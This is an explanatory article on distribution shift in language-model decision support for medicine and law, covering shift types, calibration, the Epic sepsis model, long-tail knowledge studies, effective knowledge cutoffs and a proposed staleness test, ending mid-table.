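# Distribution shift in language-model decision support: the errors it causes in high-stakes use, and how to test for it

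## What distribution shift is and how it applies to language models

Distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the data a model learned from and those of the data it receives in use. The term is used in machine learning, where programs derive their rules from examples. The problem is older than today's language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It matters a great deal in decision support, where a system advises a person who then decides, such as a doctor asking about a patient, a lawyer about a claim, or a staff officer about a plan. If those cases are unlike the ones in the training data, the advice can get worse without any change in tone.

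If x is an input, such as a patient's record with a question about it, and y is the right answer, then the training data follow a joint distribution p_train(x, y), which gives the probability of each pair. The cases that arise in use follow p_use(x, y). Distribution shift exists whenever p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies essentially this definition to language models and other large general-purpose systems.

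The inequality undermines ordinary testing, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains why formally. A developer wants to know the true risk, which is the average loss over all the cases the model will face. Nobody can compute that, so the developer computes the empirical risk, the average loss over n examples: (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and L is the penalty for a wrong one. The empirical risk approaches the true risk as n grows, provided the examples come from the same distribution as the cases in use. If they come from a different distribution, it approaches a different value, and collecting more of them makes the estimate more precise without removing the error.

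### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution p(x, y) can be factored as p(x) p(y|x) or as p(y) p(x|y), and the common names for shifts depend on which factor changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives medical examples, and matching legal ones are easy to construct.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes while the right answer to each input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a model might be trained on data from younger patients and then used for older ones. Or a legal-aid office might use a contract-review tool trained on leases negotiated between companies to review agreements that small landlords typed themselves. The correct reading of a given clause is the same in both settings, but most of the clauses the tool now processes were rare in its training data.

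In label shift, the share of cases with each answer, p(y), changes, but cases with a given answer look the same as before. For example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than at another but cause the same symptoms at both. Label shift might also affect a law firm that uses a model to pick out employment complaints worth pursuing. After a large employer dismisses its staff without notice, the share of complaints with merit might rise from one in ten to four in ten, while good complaints still read as they did before. Such shifts can greatly change how often a model's advice is right. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. If one patient in ten has the disease, the model will correctly flag 90 out of a thousand patients and wrongly flag another 90, so half its flags are right. If only one in a hundred has it, the same model will produce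 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so about 8% of its flags are right.

In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. This can happen when a hospital revises a treatment protocol or medical experts redefine a disease. For example, the Sepsis-3 criteria for sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, replaced the signs of inflammation used in Sepsis-2 with signs of organ dysfunction, so the same chart could count as sepsis under one set of criteria but not the other. Changes in law can have the same effect. If a legislature cuts the time limit for a claim from six years to three, a claim brought in the fourth year would have been in time under the old statute but is too late under the new one.

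Real cases rarely fit a single definition. Butler and colleagues argue that in healthcare several factors usually change at once, and they use a hypothetical case to show why statistics alone can mislead. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs differ, treat this as covariate shift, and give more weight to the training cases that resemble the new hospital's patients, but performance hardly improves. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the investigators should have calibrated the measurements instead. Tests for a change in inputs would have detected this shift without identifying its cause.

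### The layers of a language model's training distribution

For a hospital risk score, p_train describes one table of past patients. A language model's answers depend on text from three sources, so no single table corresponds to its p_train.

A language model's largest source of data is its pretraining corpus, the text from which it first learns to predict words. This text ends at some date, called the knowledge cutoff. The model is then fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developer does most of this, and a hospital or law firm may add a round of its own. The last source is the model's input when it is asked a question, which can include instructions, worked examples, and documents fetched by a search system (retrieval). The input changes the model's answers without changing its parameters. Yang and colleagues describe how a few worked examples in the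 prompt can adapt a model to an unfamiliar field, and cite a benchmark on which this did better than fine-tuning when examples were scarce and worse when they were plentiful. They also cite experiments on models that handle both images and text, in which the method was fragile when the worked examples differed from the case at hand.

Each layer can therefore differ from the intended use in its own way. Suppose a children's clinic asks a language model about a drug dose. The pretraining corpus may hold mostly text about adults, the fine-tuning examples may be exam questions with one clear answer, and the retrieval system may fetch a guideline that the clinic has withdrawn. Correcting the guideline would not fix the mismatches in the pretraining corpus or the fine-tuning examples.

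The clinic can read the prompt and the fine-tuning examples it wrote, but it can seldom read the rest of the model's training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* pointed out in 2022 that, because the training data of large models are often not public, outside researchers struggle to tell whether a supposedly novel test item was new to the model.

By then, a few developers had begun to release models with their training data, as *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) noted, but the large companies did not follow.

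*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the index had changed its indicators and added companies. Training data were among the topics on which companies disclosed least, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which release their models openly for download, averaged 30. IBM scored 95, which suggests that companies that disclose little do so largely by choice.

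### One adviser, two mixes of cases

Suppose a model that gives advice is right on 95% of routine cases and 60% of complex ones. Its developer tests it on a set in which 90% of cases are routine, and it scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. A clinic where half the cases are complex then adopts it, and its score there is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. This is covariate shift in its simplest form, in which the mix of cases changes but the model and the right answer to each case stay the same.

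| Per 1,000 cases | Test set (900 routine, 100 complex) | Clinic (500 routine, 500 complex) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on routine cases | 45 | 25 |
| Errors on complex cases | 40 | 200 |
| All errors | 85 | 225 |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 77.5% |

Anyone who knows the two separate rates can predict the drop, since accuracy falls by 3.5 points for every additional ten percentage points of complex cases. The 91.5% alone is not enough to predict it, because a second adviser that was right on 91.5% of both routine and complex cases would have had the same test score and no drop in the clinic.

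Concentrated errors do more harm when many decisions depend on one model. Suppose a hundred hospitals each admit a patient with the same unusual set of symptoms, which doctors misjudge four times in ten. If each hospital relies on its own doctor, and the doctors err independently, about forty patients receive wrong advice, and the disagreement between doctors leads someone to look again. If all the hospitals consult one model and it gets those symptoms wrong, all hundred patients may receive the same wrong advice, and a second opinion from the same model is likely to repeat it. Across many different illnesses, the model and the doctors could make equal numbers of errors, but the model's errors would fall on the same kind of patient each time, with no disagreement between hospitals to draw attention to them.

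### AUROC, calibration and expected calibration error

Many systems return a risk score or a stated confidence along with, or instead of, an answer. Accuracy does not measure how good these numbers are.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking, as the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For example, suppose two patients with sepsis score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Dividing every score by ten doesn't change AUROC, because the order stays the same, but a doctor who read the new scores as probabilities would think every patient was at low risk.

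Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Of 100 answers given at 90% confidence, a well-calibrated model gets about 90 right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch as a single number, with 0 being a perfect score. To compute it, an evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right (80%), and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 22 are right (55%). The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

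Like accuracy, ECE is an average, so it can hide large errors on some types of case. Suppose the adviser from the worked example attaches a confidence of 91.5% to every answer. On the developer's test set its ECE is exactly 0, yet it is overconfident by 31.5 percentage points on complex cases. Because the confidence never varies, it cannot help a doctor tell right answers from wrong ones (its AUROC for that purpose is 0.5). In the clinic, ECE rises to 0.14, the gap between 91.5% confidence and 77.5% accuracy.

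In a survey of work published up to May 2025, Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning tends to make language models worse at estimating their own uncertainty. They also doubt the confidence that a model expresses in words, because the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy may come from accidental patterns in the training text.

### An earlier case: the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals ran into these problems before language models arrived. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American vendor of hospital record software, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed and validated the model, a penalized logistic regression (a fairly simple statistical formula), on 405,000 patient encounters, according to the Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

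In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues independently tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

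Differences between patients may not explain the whole gap, because Epic and the University of Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed that way learns in part to predict what doctors already suspect. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh called Epic's definition imprecise, though he did not call its analysis wrong. This part of the discrepancy resembles concept shift, but we can't tell from the published figures how much of the drop it explains.

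The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the patients as well. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the failure to a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may well have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective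 surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

In outside validations, the original model's AUROC has ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which trains on each hospital's own records. It uses the Sepsis-3 definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions at four health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

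The sites still differed. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set its alarm threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would have to set it at 37. At thresholds set this way, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so the results don't show how it performs untuned. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organizations were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the original.

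## Finding where the training text is thin for the intended use

Before testing a language model for a planned use, an organization can look for likely weak points. It can list the kinds of cases the model will handle, estimate how much public text covers each kind, and mark those with little coverage for testing.

Suppose a legal-aid office wants a model to help its staff advise tenants. The office's files from the past year show which kinds of question tenants ask, and how often. For each kind, staff write about twenty questions with known answers. They then search an open corpus (a body of training text that its makers have published) and count the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. With invented numbers, the worksheet might look like this:

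| Kind of question | Share of questions | Typical number of documents with both subject and answer | Deciding facts that files often omit | Order of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing practice of the county court | 35% | 4 | Which judge will hear the case | 1 |
| Rulings of the city rent board | 10% | 0 | Year the owner converted the building | 2 |
| State notice periods for eviction | 45% | 600 | Date the tenant received the notice | 3 |
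| Federal law on housing discrimination | 10% | 20,000 | Few | 4 |

Questions about the county court come first because they are common and the training text contains little about them. The office might move questions about the rent board up if a wrong answer could lead to a tenant losing their home.

The search has to look for documents that contain both the subject and the answer, because thousands of web pages may mention a county court without any of them explaining how to file there. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compared this method of counting documents with simpler ones. When the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned just the subject, or just the answer, no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly.

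An open corpus can stand in for a closed one because large collections of web text resemble each other. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five open corpora, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. The office can therefore put some trust in the order of the rows in its worksheet, but less in the counts. If a provider has licensed a legal database, its training data may also cover some kinds of question better than the search suggests. The provider's summary of its training data, which the EU's AI Act requires for general-purpose models, may show whether it used such a source, but won't show how many documents deal with one county's court.

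Staff should read a sample of the documents they find. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of theirs, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. They also discarded questions with no matching documents, because they thought the matching software had probably failed. The legal-aid office can't do that, because it is looking for questions that truly have no matching documents. When a search finds none, staff should check the result by searching for other names of the same board or rule.

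Kandpal and colleagues needed about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores to index 2.1 terabytes of text for the full search. A small office can instead use a rougher sign of coverage, such as how often later cases cite a decision or how many people view a web page about it.

### Why thin coverage causes systematic errors

During pretraining, a developer adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. For any context, this average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which each word follows that context in the training text. Suppose the text describes a set of symptoms 1,000 times, then names a common illness 950 times and a rare one 50 times. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the common illness a probability of 95%. If it always returns its most probable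 answer, it will name the common illness for every patient with these symptoms, including those who have the rare one.

A doctor might tell a rare illness from a common one by a single detail. A model can do this too if its training text often links that detail to the rare illness. If the text seldom does, the detail hardly changes the model's probabilities, and the model still answers with the common illness. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) warns, for example, that a general-purpose model might treat "abdominal pain with guarding" (a tensing of the abdominal muscles) like non-specific abdominal pain, although the two raise very different concerns.

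McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived predictions from the same training goal and tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They expected accuracy to depend on how common the task, the answer and the input are in web text, even when a fixed rule determines the answer. Their eleven tasks included simple ciphers and word games. GPT-4's results included these:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy on common version | Accuracy on rare version |
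|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a sequence of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a shift cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

The wrong answers could look natural. GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher common online, which shifts letters by 13 places. When the same sentence was encoded with a rarer shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues changed the formula to 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6 instead of the correct answer, 490.2. A hospital that uses its own variant of a well-known dosing formula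 might see similar errors, and should test for them.

GPT-4 is more than three years old, so its scores are weak evidence of how well current models decode ciphers. McCoy and colleagues also analyzed only next-word prediction and left the effects of later fine-tuning for future work. Their approach is still useful for choosing tests, because it predicts which of two equally difficult cases a model is more likely to get wrong.

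### Document counts and accuracy

Kandpal and colleagues measured how the number of relevant training documents affects a model's accuracy, using models whose training text is public. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born. On a set of trivia questions, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% correctly when its training text had around ten relevant documents for a question, and more than 55% when it had around ten thousand.

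There is some evidence that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. On a second set of questions, people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. That comparison tests reading more than recall, so the next experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained another after deleting the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but barely changed on those that had few, because the first model already did badly on them. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a small part of the fall.

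Most facts are about subjects that get little attention. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sorted people, films, books and other subjects into three groups by popularity, so that each group received about a third of the total attention. For films, the most popular group contained 767 titles and the least popular contained 7.5 million. Across all subjects, GPT-4 correctly answered 40% of questions about the most popular group, 33% about the middle group and 19% about the least popular.

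Sun and colleagues had told the models to answer "unsure" when they lacked confidence, so the models also failed in different ways. From the most to the least popular subjects, GPT-4's share of wrong answers fell from 23% to 16% because it answered "unsure" much more often. The share for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, rose from 30% to 39%. An evaluator should therefore count wrong answers and abstentions separately, because invented answers are more dangerous to a lawyer than frequent abstentions on rare cases, which make a model less useful.

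Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, found the same dependence on frequency in eight models of four designs. They trained the models on Wikipedia, and all were small, with 172 to 432 million parameters. The models chose the right option for 26% to 33% of facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, and for 79% to 89% of more frequent facts. Larger models did better on rare facts but not consistently better on frequent ones.

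Christoph and colleagues then fitted a curve to these results. If a fact appears x times in the training text, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α,

where α depends on the model and ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. For the best model, the curve gives 34% at ten appearances, 49% at a hundred and 62% at a thousand. To halve the error rate, (1 + x)^0.12 has to double, which takes about 320 times as many appearances. This figure is rough, since the same model got 85% of facts with at least 1,024 appearances right, which is better than the curve implies. It nevertheless suggests why a few extra documents about a rare subject may not help much.

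Outside researchers can't repeat these counts for the leading models of 2026 because the training text is private. They have to estimate coverage indirectly, for example from how prominent a court decision is.

### Court decisions, medical exams and hospital records

Case law suits an indirect test well because courts publish their decisions but lawyers write far more about some decisions than others. For *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues sampled 5,000 decisions each from the US Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts. They asked four models from 2023 questions such as which court decided a case and who wrote the opinion. On questions that the researchers could check against records, GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time, and Llama 2, the worst of the four, did so 88% of the time.

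Averaged over these questions, the models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, three of the four models made far fewer errors on roughly the top tenth by a citation-based measure of prominence.

Some of the difference in error rates between courts comes from the questions. GPT-4 named the wrong court for none of the Supreme Court cases, 49% of the appeals cases and 83% of the district cases. The prompt included each case's citation, which reveals the level of the court and so leaves one possible court for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals case and 94 for a district case. Guessing alone would therefore produce more errors at the lower levels. Asking whether a court affirmed or reversed the decision below avoids this problem because there are always two possible answers. On that question, GPT-4 was wrong for 40%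 of Supreme Court cases and 49% of appeals cases, a much smaller gap. When the researchers gave GPT-4 worked examples and asked for a case's citation, it did better on the lower courts than on the Supreme Court.

Lawyers' opinions of a court's importance can also mislead. The models did worse on cases from the D.C. Circuit than on those from any other circuit, though many lawyers regard it as the most influential of the federal appeals courts. A legal-aid office should therefore search for documents where it can, rather than rely only on its own sense of which courts are well known.

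Some wrong answers recurred. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and Google's PaLM 2 did the same with Justice McLean. The models were also overconfident. Dahl and colleagues measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, and GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.19. Calibration tended to be worse for lower courts, so confidence was least reliable where users most needed a warning. These models worked without retrieval, and newer ones may do much better, but an evaluator can check whether the newer models' errors follow the same pattern.

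In medical exams, the unfamiliar part may be the form of the question. Exam questions and their answers circulate widely, so a model may learn which option tends to go with a familiar description. Bedi and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers." The medical facts stayed the same, and a model could still answer correctly by ruling out every remaining option. The models they tested scored lower on the altered questions.

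This drop doesn't prove that the models had merely memorized answers, because ruling out several options can be harder than recognizing one. Doctors might lose some accuracy too. A hospital that runs this test should give the same altered questions to a few of its doctors. If the model loses much more accuracy than they do, its original exam score probably overstates how well it will handle unfamiliar cases.

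Hospital records are a more severe test because they are mostly private. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the ReMedE benchmark from 668,331 notes at NYU Langone Health. A model has to use a patient's notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death in the hospital, length of stay, the patient's burden of chronic illness, and whether an insurer will deny the claim. The test notes date from 2024, later than any notes the team used for fine-tuning.

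Without training on these tasks, models including GPT-4o and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 did well only at predicting deaths, where the best AUROC was 0.942. On the other four tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.366 to 0.717, so some models ranked patients worse than chance. Jiang and colleagues suspect that web text covers those tasks poorly. Many medical publications discuss why patients die, but insurers' reasons for refusing claims often stay in private letters.

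Jiang and colleagues also trained their own models, Lang1, on a mixture of 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of clinical notes and 627 billion tokens of web text. As pretraining went on, Lang1 improved at reading comprehension, but its AUROC on the hospital tasks stayed near or below 0.5. Presumably the notes described patients at length but seldom connected these descriptions to what happened later. The legal-aid office would face the same problem if it counted documents about a court without checking that they contained the answer.

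After fine-tuning on records with known outcomes, the 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 beat the best untuned model on every task. Its lead in AUROC ranged from 0.017 for predicting deaths to 0.237 for predicting insurance denials. It also beat a fine-tuned general model with 70 billion parameters, although the team had to use a lighter fine-tuning method for that model because of memory limits. Because Lang1 was trained on notes from the same hospital, part of its advantage may come from familiarity with how NYU's staff write.

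Medical training text doesn't always help. In *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*, general-purpose models tended to beat medical ones, particularly at answering questions. By contrast, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that specialized models with 345 million parameters beat every method that relied on worked examples in a prompt. The results may differ because medical questions and answers are common on the web, while clinical notes are not. A model sold as "medical" may therefore not cover the kinds of cases a particular hospital sees.

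### When the text omits the deciding fact

The same words can call for different answers at two sites if the circumstances differ. Suppose notes at two hospitals both say "chest pain, troponin normal." Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and its level can take hours to rise. At the first hospital, most patients have the blood test several hours after the pain begins, so a normal result is reassuring. At the second, most are tested within an hour and may need a repeat test. If the notes don't record the timing, a model receives identical text from both hospitals and can't distinguish the patients.

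*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) analyzes how missing information biases estimates of a language model's performance at a new site. Let X be the text, Z the relevant circumstances outside it, and h(X) the language model's numerical representation of the text. The omitted variables are Z and anything in X that h(X) fails to capture. To predict performance at the new site, evaluators can reweight cases from the old site to resemble the new one, and add a model that predicts the language model's loss on each case. The omitted variable bias is L_short − L, where L_short is the estimate they get by adjusting with only h(X), and L is the true expected loss, which they would get by adjusting with all the relevant information.

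The analysis assumes that cases with the same X and Z have the same expected loss at both sites, and that every combination of X and Z at the new site also occurs at the old one. Under these assumptions, the bias has a bound:

|L_short − L| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

Suppose that for every patient with the note above, the model advises against a second test. This advice is wrong for 5% of patients tested late and 25% of those tested early. At the first hospital, 10% of patients have an early test, so the model's error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. At the second, 60% have an early test, so the error rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 17%. Since the notes are identical, reweighting them doesn't change the estimate, and the evaluators predict 7% for the second hospital too, which is ten percentage points too low.

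The terms of the bound then have these values:

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error in predicting the loss from the text alone | √(0.07 × 0.93) = 0.255 |
| ν | Typical size of the weights based on the text alone | 1 |
| C_Y | How much the omitted facts would improve the prediction of the loss | 0.06 / 0.255 = 0.235 |
| C_D | How much the omitted facts would change the weights | √(0.9 × 0.444² + 0.1 × 6² − 1) = 1.667 |
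| ρ | Correlation between the omitted facts' effects on the predicted loss and on the weights | 1 |

The 0.06 is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the two groups' error rates from the 7% average. Each weight in C_D is the ratio of a group's shares at the two hospitals, which is 40%/90% = 0.444 for late tests and 60%/10% = 6 for early ones. Multiplying the five terms gives 0.10, exactly the size of the bias. In general the bias may be smaller than the bound, because evaluators can only guess at some of the terms. Lin and colleagues write ρ as a squared correlation and then square it again, which looks like a mistake but makes no difference when the correlation is 1.

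The mix of early and late tests has changed, which is covariate shift to someone who knows when each patient had the test. It looks like concept shift to someone who sees only the notes, because the correct answer for the same note is now different more often.

Evaluators can't calculate C_Y, C_D or ρ, because they depend on the missing facts. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some of the available information and measuring how much difference it makes, as a guide to plausible values. They also tested GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems and on reworked versions of them. GPT-4.1 did worse on the reworked problems than the standard adjustment predicted, and the gap was larger when the changes affected a problem's logic. But the researchers adjusted the strength of the omitted variables until the bound reached the known result. This shows that the bound can account for the gap, but not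 that an evaluator who didn't know the result would have chosen the right value.

Their other tests used product reviews, sentences rated for emotion, and hate speech, so the size of the bias in hospitals or law offices is unknown. An organization deploying a model can at least ask its staff which facts they use but don't write down. The fourth column in the legal-aid office's worksheet serves this purpose. The hospital in the example could add the time of the blood test to its notes.

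### Can a corpus be large enough to cover everything?

Training corpora have grown. Kandpal and colleagues described the largest models of their time as training on hundreds of billions of tokens, while Jiang and colleagues list 9 trillion for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model. Larger models also answer more questions about rare facts correctly. One might therefore object that a model trained on most of the public web has already seen every kind of case, so nothing is outside its training distribution.

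A model can handle cases it has not seen. The best model without fine-tuning on the task predicted deaths at NYU with an AUROC of 0.942, only 0.017 below the fine-tuned Lang1. Skills can also carry over between hospitals. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Lang1 to predict readmissions in New York and then tested it on records from a Boston hospital, where its AUROC was 0.664. Fine-tuning on the Boston records themselves gave an only slightly higher AUROC of 0.677.

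But a corpus can contain every kind of case and still have a different distribution from the cases in use, because the kinds may occur in different proportions. The close agreement between the five open corpora suggests that collecting more web text does little to change these proportions. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points as the number of relevant documents grew a thousandfold, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase. If the same relationship held for a larger corpus with the same mix, ten times as much text would add about 10 points on rare facts.

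Increasing model size alone may not close the gap quickly either. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend in BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents to estimate the size a model would need to match people or a strong specialized system. Their introduction gives an example of 10^15 parameters, but their detailed analysis puts the number above 10^18. These figures are about 6,000 and 6 million times the size of BLOOM. The trend fitted the existing models well, but extrapolating it this far gives a weak forecast, especially since developers now train small models on far more text.

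Public corpora lack the patient records that hospitals keep private and any events after the corpus cutoff. Even training on private records may not be enough, as Lang1's poor results before fine-tuning showed. In the troponin example, a model trained on unlimited notes from both hospitals could still be unable to tell early tests from late ones unless its input included the time of the test, or at least the name of the hospital.

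A stronger version of the objection is that models may become so accurate on rare cases that the remaining errors hardly matter. If a model is equally accurate on routine and complex cases, a change in their mix does no harm. This may already be true for some uses, but the legal-aid office can't establish it from the size of a corpus or a count of documents. It would have to measure the model's accuracy separately for each row of its worksheet.

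## Finding what the model knows only in an outdated form

For a typical question about eviction notice periods, the legal-aid office found 600 documents that gave the current answer, but it didn't count those that gave an older one. Suppose the state lengthened the notice period from 30 to 90 days in 2023, and another 5,400 documents still give 30 days. The model might then give every tenant the more common answer, 30 days, even though its training text contained the new rule 600 times. Including a date in the question might help, but only if the documents link each notice period to the years it applied.

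This is concept shift, and it can affect subjects that the training text covers well. Documents about old rules pile up partly because people have had longer to write them. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched the training text of OLMo 2, an open model, for the titles of Cochrane reviews, which summarize the evidence on a medical question and are often updated. Titles of older reviews tended to appear more often.

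Web crawls add to the imbalance because they keep collecting old pages. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) examined the training text of RedPajama, another open model. Its developers had included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the training text were versions from before 2023. The software used to remove duplicates had missed many near-copies, some of which differed only in spacing or citation numbers.

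### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually state a single knowledge cutoff for a model. Cheng and colleagues distinguish this stated cutoff from the effective cutoff for a particular source, which is the date of the version of that source that the model fits best. For example, a model with a stated cutoff in 2023 might mostly reflect the 2022 tax code.

They measure fit by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a passage badly. For a passage of n tokens, perplexity is

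exp(−(1/n) Σ log qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between eight equally likely tokens.

To find the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values in each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. The low point is often broad, so it is better read as a period than as an exact date.

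For RedPajama, the low point came in mid-2019, almost four years before the date of its complete copy of Wikipedia. Three models trained on a collection called the Pile had a sharp low point in March 2020, the month the Pile's makers copied Wikipedia. They deliberately included that copy three times. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. This is good evidence that the number of copies of each version affects which one a model fits best.

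The method also gives sensible results on models whose training cutoff is known. *DatedGPT* (2026) applied it to models trained only on text up to a chosen year, and perplexity began to rise steadily around that year.

An organization could repeat the measurement with about 100 documents, since the results were stable at that sample size. It would need old versions of a source, such as successive editions of a statute, and the probabilities the model assigns to text it is given, which providers of closed models may not supply. Low perplexity shows only that the wording is familiar. A model could have its lowest perplexity on the 2019 edition of a housing code and still answer correctly about an amendment that received a lot of attention in 2022, so the office also has to ask the model questions.

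### A staleness test

A staleness test measures how often a model gives the current answer to questions about rules that have changed. The legal-aid office could run one as follows:

1. Collect rules that changed on known dates, and write down the old and new answers. Lists of amendments are a good source, as are the summaries of changes in new editions of medical guidelines.
2. Ask about each rule as a client would, without naming a date or mentioning that the rule has changed.
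3. Mark each answer as current, superseded, or other, which includes "unsure."
4. Plot the share of current answers against the date of the change.
5. Ask similar questions about rules that have not changed, to see how well the model does when staleness can't be the problem.

The table below shows invented results for a model with a stated cutoff at the end of 2024.

| When the rule changed | Rules tested | Current answer | Superseded answer | Other | Share current |
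|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change since 2000 | 20 | 19 | – | 1 | 95% |
| 2015–2017 | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 2018–2020 | 20 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 80% |
| 2021–2022 | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
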